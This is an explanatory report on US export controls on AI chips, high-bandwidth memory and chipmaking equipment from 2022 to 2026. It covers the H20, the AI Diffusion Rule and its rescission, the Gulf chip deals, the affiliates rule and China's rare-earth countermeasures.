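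BIS added a second category for weaker chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models. Companies could sell these to China if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days. Chips for games and other consumer products were not controlled if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card had a TPP of about 5,285, so Nvidia designed a version for China with a TPP of about 4,707.

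The 2022 controls also had a geographical gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already extended them to Macau in January 2023 because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to the mainland. It then found reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The October 2023 rule required licences for exports to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operated. Applications for most of the added countries had a presumption of approval. BIS did not restrict the renting of computing power but asked cloud companies for advice on how to regulate it. It also added two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to the Entity List.

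### Why the H20 fell outside the limits

Within weeks, reports appeared of three new Nvidia chips for China. Each fell just below a different limit, as these commonly published values show.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Limit it narrowly avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

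The H20, the most powerful, had about half the TPP and half the density that would each have put it in the strict category. It was also just under the weaker category's limits, a TPP of 2,400 and, for slower chips, a density of 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it without notifying BIS.

The H20's large die helped keep it outside the controls. Nvidia based the chip on the same silicon as the H100 and disabled much of it, but the whole area still counted in the density calculation. A chip of the same speed on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have reached a density of 3.2 and come under control.

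The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, so it is much worse for training. It is better suited to running a finished model, because Nvidia gave it faster memory (4.0 terabytes per second, against the H100's 3.35) and, now that the rules no longer limited connection speed, the full 900 GB/s of NVLink. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one the chip has to read the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Ignoring other delays, an H20 can read it in 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 in about 21, so for one user the H20 could produce up to 57 tokens a second and the H100 up to 48.

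The H20 takes about half a millisecond to do the calculations for one token, so it can serve about 37 users each time it reads the model before its computing speed becomes the limit. The H100 could serve nearly 300. The H20's advantage is greatest when a company needs quick answers for a few users at a time, and it disappears when a busy service handles many requests together.

BIS had written the 2023 rule mainly with training in mind, and neither TPP nor performance density measures memory speed. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit and it enabled China to do AI, she would control it the next day. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, under the next administration.

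### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

American companies make many of the machines used in chip factories, but they don't make the most important ones, the lithography machines that project a chip's circuit pattern onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and since 2019 the Dutch government had not allowed it to sell any to China. ASML and Japan's Nikon also make immersion machines, the next most advanced type. When the United States restricted its own manufacturers' sales to China in October 2022, it had no agreement with the Netherlands or Japan to do the same, so Chinese factories could replace some American machines with Japanese ones and continue to buy ASML's less advanced machines.

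After months of American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding with the United States in January 2023. Japan put 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment under export control from 23 July, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Netherlands followed on 1 September with controls on more advanced immersion lithography machines and some deposition equipment. Neither government named China as the target. The Dutch government said it wanted to keep its products out of foreign weapons, avoid unwanted dependence on other countries and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive, had warned in January that China would eventually develop the machines itself if it could not buy them.

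In late August, just before the Dutch rule took effect, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it had used immersion machines to expose the same layer several times, which produces finer patterns but is slower and wastes more chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) responded to this method in October. Both the Dutch and American rules set limits based on overlay, which is how precisely a machine aligns one layer with another. The Dutch rule covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less. The American rule added those up to 2.4 nm if they went to advanced Chinese factories, and it applied to Dutch machines with any American content. ASML therefore needed an American licence for some machines that its own government did not control.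 In September 2024 the Dutch government took back the decision by requiring its own licences for the two models concerned.

The delays gave Chinese factories time to buy machines. Sales to China made up 14 per cent of ASML's machine revenue in 2022, 29 per cent in 2023 and almost half in the first half of 2024. BIS had predicted this kind of stockpiling when it defended its own short deadlines.

### December 2024: memory and more equipment

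Chinese companies were also buying parts to build their own machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) stated in April that suppliers needed a licence for parts going into Chinese-made chip equipment. A larger rule on 2 December controlled 24 more kinds of equipment and three kinds of software. An accompanying rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including equipment makers and chip factories.

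The rule also extended American control to foreign equipment that contained a chip made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains one, so the provision could reach almost any manufacturer. BIS exempted equipment from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not from South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia. The exemption rewarded governments that had their own controls and avoided another dispute with the Dutch and Japanese governments, which mattered most.

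The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the new controls by pointing to China's response to the old ones. China was supporting chip research, building new factories and funding its own equipment makers. Huang and Wennink had predicted this response and used it as an argument against controls. Both sides agreed that the restrictions had given China a stronger reason to become self-sufficient, but they disagreed on whether its companies could succeed without foreign machines and whether China would have made the same effort without the restrictions.

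High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was a new kind of target for export controls. It consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor and supplies the memory speed AI chips need. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A Chinese company that produced a fast processor still had to buy HBM from one of them, and the chip rules did not cover memory sold separately.

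BIS required a licence to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks with a memory bandwidth density, which is bandwidth divided by area, above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A typical stack of HBM2E, which was already several years old, runs at about 460 GB/s on 110 square millimetres, or about 4.2 GB/s per square millimetre. All the HBM then in production was above the limit. The foreign direct product rule extended the control to the Korean manufacturers from 31 December. By then Chinese companies had been stockpiling HBM for months.

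The memory control did not apply to HBM inside a finished processor, which BIS still judged by TPP and performance density. Nvidia could therefore still sell China the H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM, while Huawei could no longer buy the same memory for its own chips without a licence. China responded on 3 December by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and other manufacturers use.

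### January 2025: checks on chip foundries

All these limits depended on the manufacturer knowing how fast a chip was, but a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, often does not know. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but a die it had made for another Chinese company, Sophgo, matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

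The existing safeguard, a warning sign that BIS had introduced in 2023, required a foundry to investigate before making any design that had more than 50 billion transistors and used HBM. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) describes several ways around this. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a smaller die and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could prevent the foundry from examining the design file, and the file did not always show a chip's speed.

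The rule that BIS published on 16 January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. A foundry now had to assume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, was a controlled AI chip. It could overcome that assumption in three ways:

- The designer was on a list of companies that BIS had approved, or it qualified as an authorised designer. Until April 2026 most designers with headquarters in Taiwan or an allied country qualified automatically if they let the foundry report information about them to BIS.
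- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and other countries under an arms embargo, and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS had approved confirmed the same number.

The foundry can estimate the number of transistors from the density of its manufacturing process and the area of the dies, so it does not have to rely on its customer's figure. At 7 nm, with about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors (the limit) take up about 330 square millimetres of silicon, less than half the area of an A100.

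BIS also scheduled increases in the limit for chips without HBM, to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The earlier chip rules have no such schedule, so officials have to write a new rule whenever they want to raise a limit in those rules. BIS also added Sophgo and 15 other organisations in China and Singapore to the Entity List that month.

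## The worldwide AI chip licensing rule of 2025 and its withdrawal

On 15 January 2025, the day before it published the foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier chip controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips out of China and other countries of concern. The new rule also limited how many chips most other countries could buy. BIS wanted the largest clusters of AI chips, which developers need to train the most capable models, to stay in the United States and a few allied countries. The rule took effect a week before President Biden left office, but companies had until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration dropped it on 13 May.

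### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send any chip in the stricter control category to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination and on where the buyer had its headquarters.

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places with measures against diversion, the passing of chips to forbidden buyers. Companies based there needed no licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not resell the chips outside the group.

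For Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, the presumption of denial remained.

All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), formed the middle group. BIS would normally approve exports to each of these countries until it reached a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and refuse them after that. A government could raise its country's cap to as much as double by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips.

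Some purchases did not count towards the cap. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, provided it bought directly from the exporter and not through a distributor. Data-centre companies could also apply to become trusted operators, or "validated end users", if they met strict security standards. There were two versions of this status:

- Companies from the first group could get a universal authorisation to build data centres anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their computing power outside the first group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
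- Companies from the middle group could get a national authorisation, which covered one country at a time and came with its own cap.

The table converts these limits into H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
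| National authorisation, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National authorisation, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,900 |
| National authorisation, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

BIS set the caps for national authorisations so that each operator would stay about 12 months behind the largest clusters BIS expected developers to need.

### How a country would have reached its cap

If a Polish cloud company had applied to import 30,000 H100s in 2025, at 15,832 TPP (total processing performance) each, the order would have used 474,960,000 of Poland's 790,000,000 TPP allocation and left 315,040,000. If a second company had applied for 25,000 more the next year, it would have needed 395,800,000 TPP. BIS could have licensed only 19,898 of those chips, and it would have refused any further applications until the end of 2027.

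A Polish university could still have bought 1,500 H100s as a small order, and an American trusted operator could still have built a data centre near Warsaw. The second company could have applied for a national authorisation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, its purchases would then have counted towards its own cap rather than Poland's. If the Polish government had given the assurances needed to double Poland's cap, the second company could have imported its whole order, and the cap would have left room for about 44,800 more chips.

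Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so Poland could have licensed only about 21,900 of them. Chips that broke or left the country would have stopped counting towards the cap. BIS set up a public tally of each country's licences and last updated it on 10 February 2025.

### Limits on exporting model weights

The rule also introduced the first American export controls on AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it, and can more easily remove its safeguards. BIS required a licence to export unpublished weights if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. It would normally refuse applications from outside the first group. Companies from the first group could store weights in most countries without a licence if they took certain security measures.

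BIS used the amount of computation needed to train a model as a stand-in for its capabilities, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less capable than the best open one. Stealing one of those closed models would bring little benefit, because a more capable model is available for free.

A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed would carry out 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A middle-group country could therefore have trained a model using that much computation within its cap if all its chips were in one place. The cap would have kept such countries behind only if leading developers moved on to much larger models, as BIS expected them to.

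The rule made it harder for Chinese companies to train large models on rented chips. According to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, it presumed that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of the finished weights. The rule did not restrict people abroad from using American models over the internet.

### Arguments over the caps

BIS again cited Chinese companies' purchases through foreign subsidiaries. When officials extend licensing to one more country, buyers can move to another, so BIS argued for a worldwide requirement, which would also let it see where the chips were. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would build "a trusted technological ecosystem", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

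The law firm Steptoe (2025) cites a 2023 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers could bring up to 12,500 chips a year into China, but adds that the true number may be far higher. Smuggling is a reason to check buyers everywhere. The caps, which applied even to an honest Polish company, addressed a separate concern about where companies would train the most advanced models.

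Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security. The company argued that the United States had won its lead by competing and sharing its technology, and would squander that lead through bureaucracy. Nvidia stood to lose sales, and in making its claim about security it ignored the evidence that Chinese companies were buying chips through third countries. But some AI companies agreed with Nvidia, while others, including Anthropic, publicly supported the rule.

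Allies objected to being placed in the middle group. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first group, although goods move freely among all 27. The European Commission protested on the day the rule came out, and Steptoe names Poland and Israel among the unhappy governments. The caps also didn't depend on a country's size, so India had the same limit as Malta.

Other critics warned that the caps would push undecided countries towards Chinese suppliers. This argument was stronger for later years than for 2025, when Huawei could make few AI chips. In June 2025 Kessler, the new head of BIS, told Congress he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 that year, most or all of them for customers in China.

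To show how tight the limits were, Steptoe says the chips allowed under a national authorisation in 2027 would use at most 0.2 gigawatts, while AI data centres were forecast to need an extra 68 gigawatts by then. The comparison exaggerates the effect because it sets one company's limit in one country against worldwide demand.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule. Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime and called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, the administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with other countries. It promised a replacement but did not have one ready.

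On the same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American rules. The chip controls from 2022 and 2023 remained in force, so exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed a licence, as the law firm O'Melveny pointed out. Exports to Poland, India and most of the middle group no longer needed one.

The text of the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, and exporters could already use parts of it. For example, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* describes a customs filing code specifically for the small-order exemption. The following January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased controls on H200 exports to China by amending a paragraph that the Diffusion Rule had introduced. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take.

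Chinese companies outside China caused the most confusion. The Diffusion Rule had replaced the 2023 licence requirement for sales to them with its worldwide requirement, which BIS then said it would not enforce. Some lawyers assumed that the 2023 requirement still applied. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* listed it among the controls that BIS had left in place.

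BIS confirmed this reading in guidance on 31 May 2026. The 2023 requirement had never lapsed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that non-enforcement had left an opening for a year and it was unclear how many chips had gone through it. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

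BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. The rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement, the controls on model weights, the small-order exemption and the trusted-operator programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The limit for the small-order exemption had been more than twice the new rule's limit of 12 million TPP for data centres that serve Chinese companies, as WilmerHale notes. The Diffusion Rule had been in the regulations for 22 months, and BIS had never enforced it.

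### Chip agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Trump arrived in Riyadh on the day BIS announced the withdrawal. During his Gulf visit, American companies and officials agreed to supply AI chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, and to data centres in the UAE, where the main local company is G42. The press reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That many chips, at 36,000 TPP each, would have been about 23 times the old three-year cap.

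The Biden administration had already negotiated chip sales to G42 in 2024, on condition that the company improved its security and reduced its work with Chinese technology companies. The Trump administration added an investment condition, under which the UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. The UAE also pledged about $1.4 trillion for American energy and AI projects over ten years and accepted security terms that included removing Huawei equipment, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

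In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain. It is unclear whether this limit applied to each company or to both together. At 36,000 TPP per chip, 35,000 chips come to 1.26 billion TPP, well above the Diffusion Rule's basic cap of 790 million for a country, though half as many chips would have been within the cap. The licences do not show how many chips the companies received.

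Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had assembled the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in its UAE data centres under licences from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 that September.

In July 2026 BIS amended its country groups in the UAE's favour. Most exports of advanced chips to the UAE still need a licence, with a presumption of approval. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that sellers need no licence if the recipient and all the end users are on a BIS list of approved entities. Most of the countries added to the licence rules in 2023 already had the presumption of approval, so the list was probably the more valuable concession. The November 2026 rule kept both the presumption and the list, but its limits on data centres that serve Chinese companies also apply in the UAE.

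### The American AI Exports Program

The administration also began to promote exports of American AI through the American AI Exports Program. Trump ordered its creation on 23 July 2025, in one of three orders he signed alongside his AI Action Plan, as Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes. On 1 April 2026, the Commerce Department opened a 90-day period for groups of American companies to apply. A standing group must offer a complete package, from chips and data storage to models, security and applications. Companies can also form a group for one foreign project and supply only the parts it needs. The Commerce Secretary chooses the groups after consulting other departments. The programme does not replace the licences that BIS requires.

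In early March 2026, just before the department announced the call for applications, the press reported on a draft BIS rule that would have restored worldwide licensing. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a faster Blackwell model, would have faced light controls, and larger buyers would have needed approval in advance. A single buyer with more than 200,000 would have had to invest in American AI, and its government would have had to give security assurances.

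A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's position, and the administration withdrew it by 13 March. Saif Khan, a security official under Biden, thought the draft could help limit the spread of the technology, but he worried that the administration wanted such broad controls as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

### What separate agreements change

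No agreement replaced the Diffusion Rule for most countries in the middle group. Poland and India can now buy any number of chips without an American licence, as long as the chips do not go to Chinese companies or to data centres that serve those companies on a large scale. Separate agreements matter most to countries whose imports still need a licence, such as the Gulf states.

Under the Diffusion Rule, each of these countries would have known how much it could buy until 2027 and what it had to do to get more. Under separate agreements, the amount depends partly on what a government can offer in return. The UAE could offer very large investments, while Vietnam, which has also needed licences since 2023, can offer much less. Separate agreements can include more specific terms than a general rule, such as the removal of Huawei equipment. But the UAE's investments in America do not help stop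 Chinese organisations from obtaining chips in Abu Dhabi. Steptoe warned in 2025 that a patchwork of agreements could make diversion easier.

Separate agreements are also harder for outsiders to check, because individual licences are confidential, whereas BIS had planned to publish how much of each country's cap had been used. BIS could remove a company from the UAE list with another rule, but would have much more trouble recovering chips that had already arrived.

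## The H20 ban, its reversal and the trade truce of 2025

The Trump administration was bargaining with China while it replaced the Diffusion Rule with separate agreements. Between April and November 2025, it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, extended the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and suspended that extension. China tightened its controls on rare earths and other minerals during the same months, then suspended some of them.

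### The April licence requirement

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials notified the company directly and published no rule, so the public learned of the change from a filing to investors on 15 April. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), the requirement also applied to exports to other countries under an American arms embargo and to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or those countries. It covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

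The 2023 chip rule had limited neither kind of bandwidth. Officials said they were worried that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* claimed that the internet company Tencent had already done so, installing H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach of existing controls" on supercomputers. If the group was right, the United States already had a rule against this use but was not enforcing it well. A licence requirement for every H20 would let officials examine orders before the chips shipped.

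Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and for supplies it had committed to buy. The actual charge was lower, at about $4.5 billion, because the company could reuse some materials. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter, before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. The charge and the lost sales partly concern the same chips, so adding them would overstate the damage. Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter of the charge still rose 69 per cent from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion.

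### Permission in July, licences in August

In late May the government also told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June and agreed that China would speed up its exports of rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets and many electronic products. The United States lifted the software restrictions in early July. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that officials had assured it that they would grant the licences.

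Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the H20 in its trade deal with China over magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used the chip in the negotiations. Lutnick also said he wanted to sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology, and that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best product.

These explanations did not address the supercomputer risk that officials had cited in April. Keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia chips might reduce demand for Huawei's, but Huawei's output in 2025 was small, so Chinese companies had few good substitutes for the H20 in the short term. In late July a group of former officials and researchers, including Trump's former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, urged Lutnick to restore the ban. They argued that the H20 was well suited to running advanced models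 and would speed up Chinese AI development.

The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China* reported that the Commerce Department began issuing licences in August. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump two days before the news came out. Neither the department nor Nvidia would say how many licences had been issued, who could buy the chips or how much they could spend.

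### The 15 per cent payment

Trump then announced that the government would receive 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China. He said he had first asked for 20 per cent. The arrangement also covered Nvidia's rival AMD, according to Fortune (2025).

On 27 August Colette Kress told Nvidia's investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned in a filing quoted by Fortune (2025) that a request for a share of its revenue could lead to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay. The government proposed a larger payment for the H200 that December, when it was still unsettled whether it could legally charge for export permission.

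Nvidia expected to sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political problems eased, according to a transcript published by AlphaStreet, but it left these sales out of its official forecast. The government would have received $300 million to $750 million from them. By late August, Nvidia had not shipped any chips under the new licences, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

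### Beijing discourages purchases

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The company denied that its chips had "backdoors" that would let someone access or control them remotely. In August the press reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work.

The security concern may have been genuine, since American lawmakers were then proposing that exported AI chips report their location. But discouraging purchases of the H20 also gave Huawei and other Chinese chip designers more customers, which the Chinese government wanted anyway.

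Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July, although it made about $650 million in unrestricted sales of the chip elsewhere. H20 sales totalled about $50 million the following quarter. Kress said that large orders had not come because of politics and growing competition in China. The July decision therefore restored very little of the trade that the April requirement had stopped. The government's 15 per cent share of that quarter's sales would have been $7.5 million at most.

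### How the affiliates rule counted ownership

On 29 September 2025 BIS greatly expanded the reach of the Entity List without adding any names to it. Previously, an entry covered a company and any branch that was legally part of it, but not a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed that too. A listed company could therefore create a new subsidiary and continue buying. BIS had to list each subsidiary by name, as it did with 152 Huawei affiliates in 2019 and 2020.

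The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically applied the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. The bureau borrowed this ownership test from the Treasury's sanctions rules and also applied it to companies owned by listed foreign military buyers and by certain people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

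BIS illustrates the rule with two listed companies, A and B, and two unlisted ones, C and D:

1. A owns 35 per cent of C, and B owns 15 per cent. Their stakes add up to 50 per cent, so the rule covers C.
2. C owns 50 per cent of D. Because the rule already covers C, it covers D as well.

Exporters must apply the 50 per cent test separately at each level of ownership, not multiply the stakes along the chain, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Multiplying would give A and B only 25 per cent of D (0.50 × 0.50). If A held 34 per cent of C instead of 35, the combined stake in C would be 49 per cent, and neither C nor D would automatically come under the rule.

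D also faces the strictest terms that apply to any listed company in the chain. Suppose sales to A require a licence for everything under American export control, with a presumption of denial, while sales to B require one for fewer goods and get case-by-case review. Sales to D are then subject to A's terms. A's terms would still apply if A and B swapped stakes, leaving A with only 15 per cent of C.

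The test can miss a company that mostly belongs to a listed one. Davis Polk, another law firm, describes such a case under the Treasury's version. A listed company owns 49 per cent of a holding company and 40 per cent of a second business, and the holding company owns the other 60 per cent. The listed company's total interest in the business is 69.4 per cent (0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40), but the Treasury counts only the 40 per cent held directly, because the 49 per cent stake in the holding company is below the threshold. BIS had not expressly said that it would do the same, but Davis Polk thought it likely because BIS had adopted the Treasury's rule.

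Exporters had to find out who owned their foreign customers, because the government's screening list would no longer name every restricted company. If an exporter knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but not how much, it had to find out or apply for a licence, unless an exception applied. BIS could penalise exporters even for honest mistakes. The agency argued that businesses already made similar checks to comply with Treasury sanctions. That experience would help large exporters more than small ones that had never needed to trace ownership.

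BIS expected the change to produce only about 245 more licence applications a year. That number is a poor measure of the cost to exporters, who would have to check many customers that turned out to need no licence and would probably give up some sales to avoid the risk.

### China's rare-earth and mineral controls

China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony in September 2024. After the American chip rules of December 2024, it banned shipments of all three to the United States, along with superhard materials such as industrial diamonds, and tightened its checks on graphite exports. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies obtained the metals through third countries.

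In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. China mines about 69 per cent of the world's rare earths and has about 85 per cent of processing capacity, according to the Turkish news report *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (Ekonomim, 2025). A new mine elsewhere would not replace Chinese supplies if its ore still had to go to China for processing.

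On 9 October the Chinese government issued six announcements that went much further. They covered five more rare earths, equipment for processing them, lithium batteries, graphite for battery electrodes and superhard materials. China also restricted the technology for mining and separating rare earths and for making magnets, as well as help with installing or repairing production lines.

Part of the package resembled American export controls. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the products' value. China would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for making advanced memory, and for AI research with possible military uses. It would normally refuse exports to buyers on its restricted lists and to companies at least 50 per cent owned by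 those buyers.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes the October controls as China's response to the affiliates rule. China's Commerce Ministry supported this account on 12 October, when it complained about that rule and other recent American measures. But officials probably needed more than ten days to prepare six detailed announcements, so the affiliates rule may have affected their timing more than their content. Trump responded to the controls by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.

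### The one-year suspensions and their extension

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Bessent confirmed afterwards that the United States had agreed to suspend the affiliates rule in exchange for a pause in China's rare-earth controls, according to The Telegraph India. The United States also halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and China agreed to buy American soybeans. Trump withdrew his threat of a 100 per cent tariff.

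China suspended the October controls on 7 November and the mineral ban two days later. The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks when its suspension began on 10 November. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the rule from its regulations until 10 November 2026, when it was scheduled to return without another decision by officials.

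In late September 2026 Bessent announced that the two countries had extended their truce to 10 January 2027. This did not settle the status of the affiliates rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) warned exporters that BIS still had to change the suspension's end date in its regulations. BIS published a rule doing so on 9 November, the last day of the original suspension, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). It did not change the affiliates rule itself or consider the public comments on it.

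China extended the pause in its October controls on the same day, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. China extended the suspension of its mineral ban on 24 November.

| Measure | Original suspension | Extended to |
|---|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's controls of 9 October 2025 | 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
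| China's ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and its stricter graphite checks | 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

China did not suspend its April 2025 controls on seven rare earths. The White House said in November 2025 that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. The National Law Review thought this would effectively remove some controls dating from 2023. But a year later exporters still needed Chinese licences and China still barred sales to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institute, pointed out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). She described the November extension as prolonging a pause in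 restrictions aimed specifically at the United States.

### Security reasons and bargaining

The affiliates rule is the clearest evidence that the United States traded an export control for concessions. In September 2025 BIS wrote that the old standard did not adequately protect national security. Six weeks later it returned to that standard without claiming that the danger had passed, saying only that it would continue to evaluate American security and foreign policy interests. Its suspension rule does not mention China or the Busan agreement, but Bessent openly described an exchange. Both governments suspended their measures for about a year, and both later chose 10 January as the new end date for the main ones.

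The reasons for the H20 reversal are harder to separate. Lutnick and Bessent both linked it to the trade talks, and the reversal came soon after the United States had lifted its software restrictions. But Huang had also lobbied for the change, and Lutnick believed that selling the chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. The 15 per cent payment became public only in August, so it is weak evidence of why officials changed their minds in July.

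There is less reason to think that officials imposed the H20 requirement in April as a bargaining tool. They restricted memory and interconnect bandwidth, which matter in large computer systems, and their stated concern was supercomputers. They could still have found the restriction useful in negotiations later.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had excluded from negotiation all export controls "that are national security issues", according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The same article says the administration had kept most of the restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that began in October 2022. The Busan agreement had also left these in place.

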